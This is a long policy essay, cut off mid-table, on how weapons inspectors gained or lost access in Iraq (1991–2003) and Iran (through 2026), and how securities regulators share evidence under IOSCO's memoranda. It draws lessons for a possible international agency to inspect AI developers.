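The US Senate could attach conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention because the United States was free to stay out of it. Iraq had far less choice about the weapons inspectors who arrived in 1991. It had invaded Kuwait the year before, an American-led coalition had driven it out, and the terms of the ceasefire included inspections.

### Access as a condition of the ceasefire

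The UN Security Council adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures on a state without the state's consent. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km, and give them up for destruction. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this and left nuclear weapons to the IAEA. Iraq accepted three days later, but it had just lost a war and was under a trade embargo.

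Resolution 707 followed in August, after inspectors had caught Iraq hiding equipment. It demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors chose, and barred Iraq from moving or destroying relevant material without UNSCOM's consent. In October, Resolution 715 approved long-term monitoring, which Iraq rejected for two years.

These terms became known as "anywhere, anytime" inspection. UNSCOM could inspect without an accusation from another state, which the OPCW needs for a challenge inspection, or a question about a declaration, which the IAEA often needs. If Iraq refused, the Council could keep the embargo in place, and its members could threaten force. But UNSCOM had no troops, so when guards blocked a gate, the inspectors could only watch the exits and report to New York. The Council could not impose such terms on the United States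 or China, where most leading AI developers are based, because each can veto its resolutions.

### The early refusals

In September 1991 IAEA inspectors searched a building in Baghdad that American intelligence had identified, and found many papers on a nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took some of them back. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the car park. The Security Council's president then issued a statement threatening enforcement, and Iraq let them go with the documents.

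According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British inquiry into the 2003 war, British intelligence concluded the next month that Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon by 1993 if the 1991 war had not happened. That was two years earlier than analysts had thought. The discovery of this programme led to the IAEA's Additional Protocol.

In July 1992 UNSCOM wanted to search the Ministry of Agriculture, where it believed Iraq kept weapons records. Iraq refused for about three weeks. According to a White House chronology, published by Fox News as *Timeline detailing history of efforts to obtain weapons inspections in Iraq*, the inspectors got in only after Council members threatened enforcement. Iraq also won a concession that the inspectors who entered would come from countries that had not fought in the war. They found signs that someone had removed material while the team waited outside.

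The United Nations chronology of the inspections includes several smaller disputes of the same kind.

| Date | What the inspectors wanted | What Iraq did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | To stop lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment | Fired warning shots | The Council sent a mission to Baghdad | Inspectors later seized and destroyed the equipment |
| January 1993 | To fly their own aircraft into Iraq | Barred the flights | American, British and French air strikes | Flights resumed |
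| June 1993 | To install cameras at missile test stands | Refused | The Council warned of serious consequences | Iraq agreed |
| November 1996 | To take missile engine parts abroad for analysis | Refused | The Council demanded their release | Iraq agreed in February 1997 |

The 1993 strikes were a response both to Iraq's refusal of access and to its incursions into the demilitarised zone on the Kuwaiti border. A senior UN lawyer later wrote that UN members hardly protested against the strikes. Within a few years the Security Council was much less united.

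### Special rules for sensitive sites

Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq quickly handed over a large store of documents and blamed him for hiding them. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraqi officers had burned about a quarter of the papers before planting the rest on his chicken farm. The officers threw dirt on the boxes to make them look as if they had been there for years.

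UNSCOM now began investigating the organisations that hid the material, including the security services that protected Saddam, so its searches came much closer to him. In March 1996 Iraq delayed teams at five sites for up to 17 hours. On 12 June the Council passed resolution 1060, demanding immediate access, and the next day Iraq turned away another team.

UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, then negotiated special rules for what Iraq called sensitive sites. A small group would enter first, after some delay, while other inspectors watched the exits, with helicopter surveillance overhead. Ekéus told the Iraq Inquiry that this kept the buildings under control. The United States and Britain disliked the compromise, and Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, later described any concession on a Council resolution as a step onto a slippery slope.

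Events in September 1997 largely supported the critics. Inspectors waiting outside a sensitive site filmed people burning documents and tipping the ash into a river. Watching the exits could stop lorries from removing material but could not prevent its destruction inside. The agreement still had some value, because the alternative in June 1996 had been no entry at all, and Iraq blocked or delayed only a small share of the more than 870 site visits that teams made in the six months to October 1997. The blocked or delayed visits were probably the ones that mattered most to Iraq.

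### The exclusion of American inspectors

On 23 October 1997 five of the Council's 15 members, including France, Russia and China, abstained on a resolution threatening a travel ban on Iraqi officials. Six days later Iraq announced that it would no longer work with Americans on UNSCOM's teams, and demanded an end to flights by an American U-2 spy plane that took photographs for the commission. Iraq's exclusion of the Americans briefly reunited the Council, which imposed the ban unanimously on 12 November.

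Iraq expelled the Americans the next day, and UNSCOM withdrew most of its other staff. Sending teams without Americans would have let Iraq choose its own inspectors. The IAEA also suspended its monitoring because Blix thought the two bodies had to act together, although Iraq had said that all IAEA staff were welcome. Russia negotiated the inspectors' return, and the full staff resumed work on 22 November.

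Iraq had failed to exclude inspectors by nationality, but the inspectors had been away for more than a week, and UNSCOM had already reported that Iraq was moving equipment without authorisation. If a government refused an AI agency's inspectors from a rival country but admitted the rest, the agency would face the same choice between continuing without them and withdrawing everyone.

### The presidential sites and the bombing

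In December 1997 Iraq declared a new category of presidential and "sovereign" sites closed to inspectors. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Iraq would also keep inspectors out of the "most secret rooms" at other sites. The dispute narrowed to eight presidential sites, and American and British forces gathered in the Gulf.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed an agreement with Iraq on 23 February 1998. Iraq promised access to the eight sites under special procedures, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors. Inspectors completed the first visits by 4 April, more than three months after Iraq closed the sites. They found the buildings largely empty, and at the sites outside Baghdad they saw no documents or computers. The visits established that the UN could enter, but after such long warning the inspectors could learn little about what the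 sites had once held.

Iraq stopped cooperating with disarmament inspections in August 1998 and with monitoring on 31 October. It relented two weeks later, when American air strikes were imminent. In December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The Irish Times' *The key dates in the arms dispute* records that the inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American strikes began. Britain joined the bombing, which lasted four days.

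UNSCOM never returned, and Iraq had no UN weapons inspections of this kind for almost four years. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam later regarded the bombing as the worst he could expect from the West. Threats of force had repeatedly got inspectors into buildings, but carrying out the threat ended their access and left Iraq with less to fear.

### The spying disclosures

Iraq had complained for years that the inspections were a cover for American spying. Its complaints focused on Scott Ritter, an American who led searches for hidden material. When Iraq stopped his team in January 1998 and called him a spy, the Americans rejected the charge, according to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998).

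In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had helped UNSCOM listen to the communications of Iraq's security services. UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to listen, because those services were hiding weapons records. But they also guarded Saddam, whom Washington wanted to remove, so the same recordings could help plan a coup or an air strike. Many of the targets bombed in December 1998 had belonged to these services. In March the *Post* reported that American spies had also used the UN's monitoring equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge.

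The disclosures badly damaged UNSCOM's claim to be neutral. Russia, which had already turned against Butler, now had a much stronger case for replacing the whole organisation. The spying began years after the obstruction of 1991 and so does not explain it, but it makes Iraq's later refusal to open presidential sites easier to understand. Iraq also spied on the inspectors. Its intelligence service listened to their communications, tried to recruit them, and tried to learn which sites they would visit so that it could clear those sites first.

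UNSCOM was vulnerable to this because it depended on governments. Member states lent it most of its staff, and American intelligence led the IAEA team to the building where the team found the nuclear papers in 1991. An AI agency would probably depend on the few countries that understand the most capable models, and their intelligence services would be very interested in a rival's model weights.

### UNMOVIC's return

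In December 1999 the Council voted, with France, Russia and China abstaining, to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Blix headed from 2000. Its inspectors were UN employees, and Blix accepted intelligence from governments without giving them any in return. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

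Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. It cancelled the special procedures for presidential sites and let UNMOVIC interview scientists inside or outside Iraq without Iraqi officials present. Inspectors returned on 27 November. Over the next 16 weeks they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and Iraq admitted them almost everywhere without delay. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began destroying the missiles under UN supervision in March. But few scientists agreed to private interviews, and Iraq still could not prove what had happened to its old weapons.

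Blix told the Council on 7 March 2003 that the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. UNMOVIC had better access than UNSCOM ever had, but getting it took a large army on Iraq's borders, and the governments that had sent the army were unwilling to keep it there while the inspectors finished.

### How missing records became hidden weapons

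UNSCOM drew up a "material balance" for each type of weapon. It added up what Iraq had imported and made, subtracted what Iraq had used or could show had been destroyed, and classed the rest as "unaccounted for".

Suppose Iraq had 100 warheads, fired 20, handed over 50 and secretly blew up 30. If it kept no proof that it had destroyed those 30, UNSCOM would list them as unaccounted for, just as it would if Iraq had buried them in the desert.

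The Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Saddam ordered Kamil to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991, because the inspections were more thorough than he had expected. Iraq kept poor records of the destruction. By October 1997 UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, but not for 550 shells filled with mustard agent or about 4,000 tons of chemicals used to make poisons.

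Before the 1991 war, British intelligence estimated that Iraq held 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The estimate assumed that factories able to make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year had run at full capacity for two years. Later assessments repeated the total without explaining the assumption, so Iraq's declarations looked too low.

Iraq's refusals strengthened suspicions that it still had banned weapons. In October 1997 UNSCOM told the Security Council that inspectors with full access would very probably find banned items, and that Iraq's obstruction tended to confirm this. The Iraq Survey Group later found no large stockpiles. Its head, Charles Duelfer, said that Iraq had begun destroying its banned weapons in 1991 and had none by 1996, according to PBS's *Report shows no WMD in Iraq*.

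Saddam had other reasons to obstruct the inspectors. He wanted to protect himself and preserve the knowledge needed to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. He also wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still be armed, and until late 2002 many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether it was, RFE/RL reported. Iraq came to associate cooperation with more trouble after it handed over the chicken-farm documents and faced more intrusive inspections as a result.

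A refusal is strong evidence of guilt only if an innocent party would probably have agreed. Iraq had reasons to refuse whether or not it had weapons, so its refusals were weaker evidence of weapons than many governments thought. They did show that Iraq was hiding something. In the early years this included real weapons, but later it was mostly documents and plans. An AI developer with valuable trade secrets would also have innocent reasons to keep inspectors out. Punishing the refusal itself, as the EU's AI Act does, is safer than treating it as proof of a dangerous model.

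### What the inspections achieved

By May 1994 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 480,000 litres of chemical agent, 28,000 chemical munitions and more than a million kilograms of the chemicals used to make such agents. It demolished Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological weapons, in 1996. President Clinton said in 1998 that the inspectors had destroyed more of Iraq's capacity for weapons of mass destruction than the Gulf War had.

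The claim is plausible for chemical agents and biological weapons. It is less convincing for factories, because the 1991 bombing had already destroyed or damaged most of the chemical weapons plants and hit most of the nuclear sites that the coalition had identified. Priest and Pincus (2004), summarising Duelfer's report, credited both the war and the inspections with ending Iraq's weapons capability.

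The threat of inspection may also have led Iraq to destroy missiles itself, an effect these totals leave out. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 operational missiles in July 1991. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 others that summer, which the Iraq Survey Group attributed to fear of the inspectors.

UNSCOM exposed the biological programme without entering a palace. It compared the equipment and growth media (nutrients for culturing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could explain. It confronted Iraq with the gap in February 1995, and on 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk. Suppliers' records could help an AI agency in the same way, for example by showing that a developer had rented far more computing power than it declared.

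The Council imposed the strongest access terms it could, but Iraq still did not cooperate fully, partly because it came to doubt that cooperation would bring any reward. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraq's exports was to end once Iraq had disarmed. But in March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that disarmament alone should end sanctions, and looked forward to a change of government in Baghdad. Ekéus told the Iraq Inquiry that Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, then warned him it would be almost impossible to persuade Saddam that cooperating was worthwhile.

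## Refused and delayed access in Iran

Iran negotiated its terms, whereas the Security Council had imposed terms on Iraq. In July 2015 Iran agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the EU and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more inspection than the IAEA's ordinary rules required, and in return the others lifted sanctions. Nobody signed the deal, and the US State Department told Congress that it was a political commitment, not a treaty.

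The IAEA also had rights in Iran that did not come from the JCPOA. A safeguards agreement has covered Iran's nuclear material since 1974. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and under the JCPOA it agreed to apply the protocol provisionally from January 2016. The protocol sets no deadline for settling a dispute over complementary access to an undeclared place, but the JCPOA added one.

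### The 24-day clause

The procedure in paragraphs 74 to 78 of the deal's first annex, which the UN Security Council (2016) reproduces, applies when the IAEA suspects undeclared nuclear work, or a breach of the deal, at a place Iran has not declared. Only the IAEA can start it.

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| No limit | The IAEA explains its concern and Iran answers |
| 0 | The IAEA requests access in writing, with reasons |
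| 14 | Iran and the IAEA agree on access or on another way to settle the matter |
| 21 | If they have not agreed, a Joint Commission advises on the "necessary means" |
| 24 | Iran carries them out |

The 24 days started only with the formal request, so a slow exchange of questions beforehand could add weeks. Military sites were not exempt, although the IAEA could not use its requests to interfere with military activities.

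Iran, the six powers and the EU each had one vote on the commission. Its rules, in *Annex IV* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), let five votes decide a dispute over access and set no quorum, so members could not block a decision by staying away. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had the five votes needed, so they could decide a dispute even if Iran, Russia and China all objected.

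Supporters and analysts disagreed about what those five votes could achieve. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, described the commission's decisions as binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a Washington think tank, thought the word "advise" suggested that the powers would not decide for themselves what Iran had to do. The text partly supports both readings. Iran promised to implement the necessary means within three days, but the commission could choose means that did not include letting inspectors in.

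The deal's access clause had no penalty of its own. If Iran still refused on day 24, another participant could start the deal's general dispute procedure, which took about 35 days, and then notify the Security Council. The UN's old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not have blocked the sanctions' return. A refusal could have brought back sanctions about three months after the first request for access.

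### Whether 24 days lets a state clean a site

Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, compared the clause to giving a drug dealer 24 days' notice of a search. The US energy secretary, the physicist Ernest Moniz, answered that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. Inspectors already had some evidence for this from 2003, when Iran kept them from taking samples at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop for months while it renovated the building. They still found enriched uranium particles there.

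A warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, later provided a better test of inspection after a delay. Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly in September 2018 that Iran kept nuclear equipment and material there. By the time IAEA inspectors took samples in February 2019, Iran had removed the shipping containers and cleared the site. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, even though the delay was more than five times as long as the JCPOA allowed.

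The containers were gone by the time inspectors arrived. In a 2025 assessment, the Agency concluded that Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from an old undeclared programme at Turquzabad until 2018. It could not tell whether Iran had used up the uranium, mixed it with declared stocks or hidden it elsewhere. Inspectors who arrive late may be able to prove that a state broke the rules without finding what it hid.

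A more thorough clean-up can remove the traces. Iran razed a site at Lavisan-Shian, also in Tehran, in 2003 and 2004 and took away soil. Samples from 2004 showed no nuclear material, and the Agency later decided that another visit would be pointless. However, the demolition was visible from space and drew suspicion.

The critics had a stronger case about work that uses no uranium. The JCPOA banned Iran from simulating nuclear explosions on computers and from developing certain detonation systems. Iran could erase a simulation in minutes and move test equipment in well under 24 days. The clause was probably strict enough to expose a secret enrichment plant, but not this kind of work.

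### The two locations Iran closed in 2020

Israeli agents stole a large archive on Iran's past nuclear work from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018. The IAEA studied the documents alongside its own information, and in summer 2019 it began asking Iran about three undeclared locations besides Turquzabad, one of which was Lavisan-Shian. Iran gave no substantive answers.

In late January 2020 the Agency requested complementary access to the other two. Iran refused within days and said it had no obligation to answer allegations about past activities. On 19 June the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 25 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to grant prompt access. Russia and China voted against the resolution, which was the Board's first critical of Iran since 2012.

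Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, flew to Tehran, and Iran and the IAEA issued a joint statement on 26 August. Iran said it would "voluntarily" open both locations. The IAEA said that, based on the information it then had, it had no further requests for access to places Iran had not declared. Inspectors had visited one location by 4 September and the second by the end of the month.

Inspectors found uranium particles at both sites. Iran had demolished most of the buildings at one, Varamin, in 2004, so the traces there had lasted about 16 years. At the other, near Abadeh, satellite images showed that Iran had knocked down buildings in July 2019, about when the Agency began asking questions.

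Under the JCPOA's 24-day procedure, the dispute should have ended by about 20 February 2020. Inspectors took seven months to get into the first location because the IAEA made its requests under the Additional Protocol and never started that procedure. Paragraph 74 of the JCPOA allowed this by preserving the IAEA's rights under the protocol.

The procedure would probably have failed anyway. The United States had left the JCPOA in May 2018, which cut the Western votes on the Joint Commission from five to four. The Europeans would have needed a vote from Russia or China, and both had opposed even the Board's resolution. Restoring UN sanctions, the final threat, would also have destroyed the deal the Europeans were trying to save.

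Pressure from the Board and a face-saving formula seem to have had more effect. The timing may also have helped, because Iran had good reason to look cooperative at the time. On 20 August the United States had tried to restore UN sanctions, claiming it could still use the JCPOA's sanctions procedure, and most of the Security Council rejected the attempt.

### Access Iran withdrew from 2021 to 2023

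Iran had warned in the JCPOA that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, its parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol unless sanctions relief came within about two months. On 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop applying the protocol on 23 February.

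The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Grossi to the Board, states that inspectors lost complementary access everywhere in Iran as a result, and could no longer enter the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Iran also stopped applying a rule that requires states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Under the older version, a state can wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

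Grossi negotiated a stopgap under which the Agency's cameras in the workshops would keep running, but Iran would keep the recordings and hand them over only if it got sanctions relief. The arrangement lapsed in June 2021, and the Agency never received the recordings. Later that year Grossi told the Board that further talks in Tehran had "proved inconclusive" (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*).

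On 8 June 2022 the Board criticised Iran again, this time over the uranium traces. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras. In September 2023 it used its right under the safeguards agreement to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the Agency's most experienced group for Iran.

Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants. According to the IAEA (2024), Grossi visited the plants at Fordow and Natanz in November 2024, and his staff inspected them regularly. The Agency therefore knew roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran could install elsewhere.

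### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared locations. The IAEA had first asked about three of them almost six years earlier. Also on 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined on 22 June.

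The Agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran cited safety and the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the Board on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but this did not satisfy Iran. He responded to the law by saying that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances.

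On 28 August Britain, France and Germany began the JCPOA procedure for restoring UN sanctions. On 9 September, while that procedure was under way, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on inspections of all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The IAEA did not publish the text because it keeps such technical arrangements confidential (IAEA, 2025).

The sanctions returned at the end of September, and Iran announced that the Cairo agreement was void. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that Iran had still let inspectors into many of the undamaged facilities that autumn. Iran never delivered its promised report on the bombed facilities. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for details of Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

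### After the attacks of 2026

In February 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles moving regularly near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi advised at American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped a second time.

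Since then inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and again in September. On 10 June the Board declared that Iran could not suspend its agreement unilaterally. The Board's resolution has the same title as Grossi's report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi said that a new interim deal between Washington and Tehran required access for his inspectors, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal. In August Iran's atomic energy chief added another condition, an approved procedure for inspecting sites in wartime (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).

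On 9 September, 15 months after the non-compliance finding, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that it was the Board's first such referral of Iran in 20 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China both opposed the referral and can veto any action.

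The largest gap in the IAEA's knowledge concerns Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg when the first strikes began, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the fissile isotope, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235 (60% of the total), enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Grossi gives the same number of bombs. Before the strikes, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg. The IAEA now does not know how much of it survives or where it is.

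The IAEA also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether Iran has resumed enrichment. In its report of 13 November, it wrote that it did not know the exact location of the newer Isfahan plant, which Iran had declared, or whether the plant contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

If inspectors returned to Iran now, they could weigh the uranium they were shown, but without cameras and seals to confirm that none had been moved in the meantime, they would have much more trouble establishing that Iran had shown them all of it.

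### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran argues that the attackers caused the loss of monitoring. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador told the Board in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. The timing largely supports him on declared facilities, which inspectors were visiting until the attacks. His argument does not explain Iran's refusals before 2025, or why inspectors cannot enter undamaged laboratories in Tehran now.

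Western governments point out that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety problem prevents inspections of the damaged sites (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). But Iran's concerns go beyond radiation and rubble. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026) reported that in November Iran cited President Trump's threats to strike its nuclear facilities again and an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme. If Iran showed inspectors where its uranium was and the information leaked, its enemies would know where to strike.

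Like Iraq's refusals, Iran's silence is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a government would also hide uranium to protect it from bombs. The safeguards agreement makes no exception for this fear, but even a binding duty to open sites is unlikely to work while other states threaten to bomb them.

### Access that rests on a political bargain

Iran lost or withdrew three kinds of access, which had different legal foundations.

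| Access | Basis | Could Iran end it lawfully? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge workshops and extra cameras | The JCPOA | Yes, since it was a political commitment | Ended in 2021, cameras removed in 2022 |
| Undeclared places | An Additional Protocol that Iran never ratified | Disputed, since Iran called its cooperation voluntary | Ended in 2021 |
| Declared facilities | A safeguards agreement in force | Only by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with three months' notice | Continued until June 2025 |

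Access under Iran's binding safeguards agreement lasted four years longer than access under its voluntary arrangements. This does not prove that the legal obligation made the difference, because Iran also had less to lose by opening plants that were already publicly known. The agreement also could not restore access after the war. But Iran could leave the voluntary arrangements with only eight days' notice, while its refusals under the safeguards agreement led to formal findings against it.

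The United States left the nuclear deal first, in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran had accepted the extra inspections in return for sanctions relief, so it had little reason to keep allowing them once the United States withdrew that relief. The IAEA lost its access as a result, though it had no say in the American decision.

The threat to restore sanctions was unusually strong because Iran's allies could not veto them, but the Europeans could carry it out only once. When they did, Iran abandoned the Cairo agreement, and the Europeans had nothing comparable left to offer or threaten. The 1998 bombing of Iraq similarly left inspectors with less leverage. A daily penalty like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act would stop when access resumed, so the refusing state would still have a reason to change its mind.

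An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a government admitted foreign inspectors in exchange for advanced chips or entry to a market. A tariff dispute might then end the inspections, even if the developers had done nothing wrong. States could reduce this risk by putting the basic duty to give access in national law and in a treaty with a long notice period for withdrawal, and offering trade concessions only in exchange for additional access.

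The agency would also need to control its own evidence. Cameras in Iran ran for more than a year after February 2021, but inspectors could not use the recordings because Iran kept them. An AI agency could require developers to deposit encrypted training and testing logs with a custodian in a third country. A government that left the agreement could then stop new records from reaching the agency, but it could not take back the old ones. Developers would object to the security risk, with some justification.

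## How financial regulators obtain information for one another

Securities regulators, who police trading in shares and bonds, usually get evidence from abroad by asking the regulator in that country to collect it for them. Under this arrangement, called mutual assistance, the firm that holds the records gets a demand from an authority it already has to obey, and no official needs to use powers on foreign territory. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, have to enter a country whose government may not want them there.

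Older ways of getting evidence from abroad are slow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still uses two of them, requests under treaties on criminal cases and formal letters from one country's courts to another's, according to its *International Enforcement Assistance*. *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (Silvers, 2021) cites US Supreme Court justice Samuel Alito's remark that evidence requested under treaties takes months or, more typically, years to arrive.

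### A test before joining

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' worldwide association, created a simpler way to exchange information with its *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made governments want better ways to trace terrorists' money. The memorandum is not a treaty and is not legally binding, so a regulator that ignores a request breaks its commitment without breaking the law.

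A regulator may sign IOSCO's multilateral memorandum of understanding (MMoU) only after showing that its own country's law gives it the powers the other signatories will rely on. To show this, it answers nine questions and attaches the relevant statutes. It must be able to obtain, directly or through another authority, records that identify the client behind a trade, trace the money through bank accounts and show who really owns a company that traded. According to IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants should also explain what penalties they can impose on someone who refuses to provide information.

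The applicant must be able to pass this information abroad, even if nobody has broken its own country's laws, and no secrecy or blocking law may prevent this. The test is more lenient about testimony, and a regulator that can take only voluntary statements may still qualify.

Teams from other regulators check an applicant's answers, and three senior IOSCO officials decide whether it passes. An applicant that fails learns exactly which powers it lacks. The check covers legal authority, so a regulator with good statutes but few capable investigators could in principle pass.

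### One request, from suspicion to evidence

Suppose someone buys shares in a French company through a broker in Singapore two days before a takeover bid and makes a large profit. The French regulator suspects insider dealing but does not know who the broker's client was. Both countries' regulators have signed the memorandum.

To get information from Singapore, the French regulator writes to its counterpart there, setting out the facts, the French law that someone may have broken, the records it wants and how they would help. It can say when it would like an answer, ask to attend interviews, and ask for precautions so that the suspect does not find out. In an emergency it can telephone first and confirm in writing.

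Singapore can refuse if complying would break its own law, if the request does not follow the memorandum's rules, or on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest". It can also refuse if it has already begun a criminal case against the same people over the same facts, or has punished them on the same charges, unless France can show that it seeks a different kind of penalty. Singapore cannot refuse merely because the trade would have been legal there. It must explain any refusal and discuss it with the French regulator, which cannot appeal to a court.

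If Singapore agrees, its officials order the broker to produce the account records, and they question the client under local procedures. A French official can sit in and suggest questions if Singapore's law allows it. The client cannot use the memorandum to block the request, but he keeps any rights he has under Singapore's law.

The French regulator can then use the evidence in its own proceedings, including public ones, or pass it to prosecutors handling the same misconduct. It needs Singapore's consent to use the evidence for an unrelated purpose, such as a tax investigation. It must otherwise keep the evidence confidential. If a French court orders it to hand the evidence to someone else, it has to warn Singapore first and claim any exemption the law allows.

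### The enhanced version

IOSCO's members approved an enhanced memorandum in 2016, and regulators could apply to join from April 2017. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* sums up the new powers in the acronym ACFIT:

- **Audit:** obtaining the working papers of a company's auditors.
- **Compel:** making a witness attend in person, with a sanction for staying away.
- **Freeze:** freezing assets for a foreign regulator, or at least advising it how to get them frozen.
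- **Internet and telephone:** obtaining subscriber and other records from service providers.

The audit power fills a gap in the original memorandum, which did not expressly cover audit papers. China's securities regulator signed that memorandum in 2007, but American inspectors spent years trying to see audit papers from China.

Membership of IOSCO's enhanced memorandum has grown slowly. Three regulators joined 27 existing signatories in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. IOSCO set up a working group to find out why eligible members were not applying faster. One likely reason is that parliaments are more reluctant to give a financial regulator access to telephone records than to trading records.

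### How much regulators use it, and how long it takes

The original memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation* (2022). By the end of 2024, 130 of 157 eligible regulators had signed, and Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that Belize has since joined. The 130 signatories form 8,385 possible pairs, so a single text removes the need for thousands of separate agreements.

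Regulators made 520 requests in 2006 and 2,374 in 2012, according to DerivSource (2013). IOSCO counted 6,359 exchanges under the two memoranda in 2024. The figures show heavy use but not how many requests succeeded.

They also do not show how long a reply takes. The memorandum sets no deadline, and IOSCO's annual report for 2024 gives no response times. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement for AI, where a developer may replace a model within months. In 2024 IOSCO adopted a handbook with time limits for dealing with signatories that fail to cooperate. IOSCO can suspend or expel them, and a member can leave on 30 days' notice.

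Joining takes much longer than sending a request. Silvers sets out a typical timetable, based on real applicants, in which a regulator signs about 13 months after deciding to join. In that time its parliament passes a law to remove obstacles such as bank secrecy.

### How a non-binding text changed national laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state join first and pass the necessary laws later, and many members have still not fully done so. IOSCO requires the laws first, so a regulator cannot join its information-sharing agreement until its country has them. IOSCO then put increasing pressure on regulators that had not joined, according to a resolution reproduced in IOSCO (2014).

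| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
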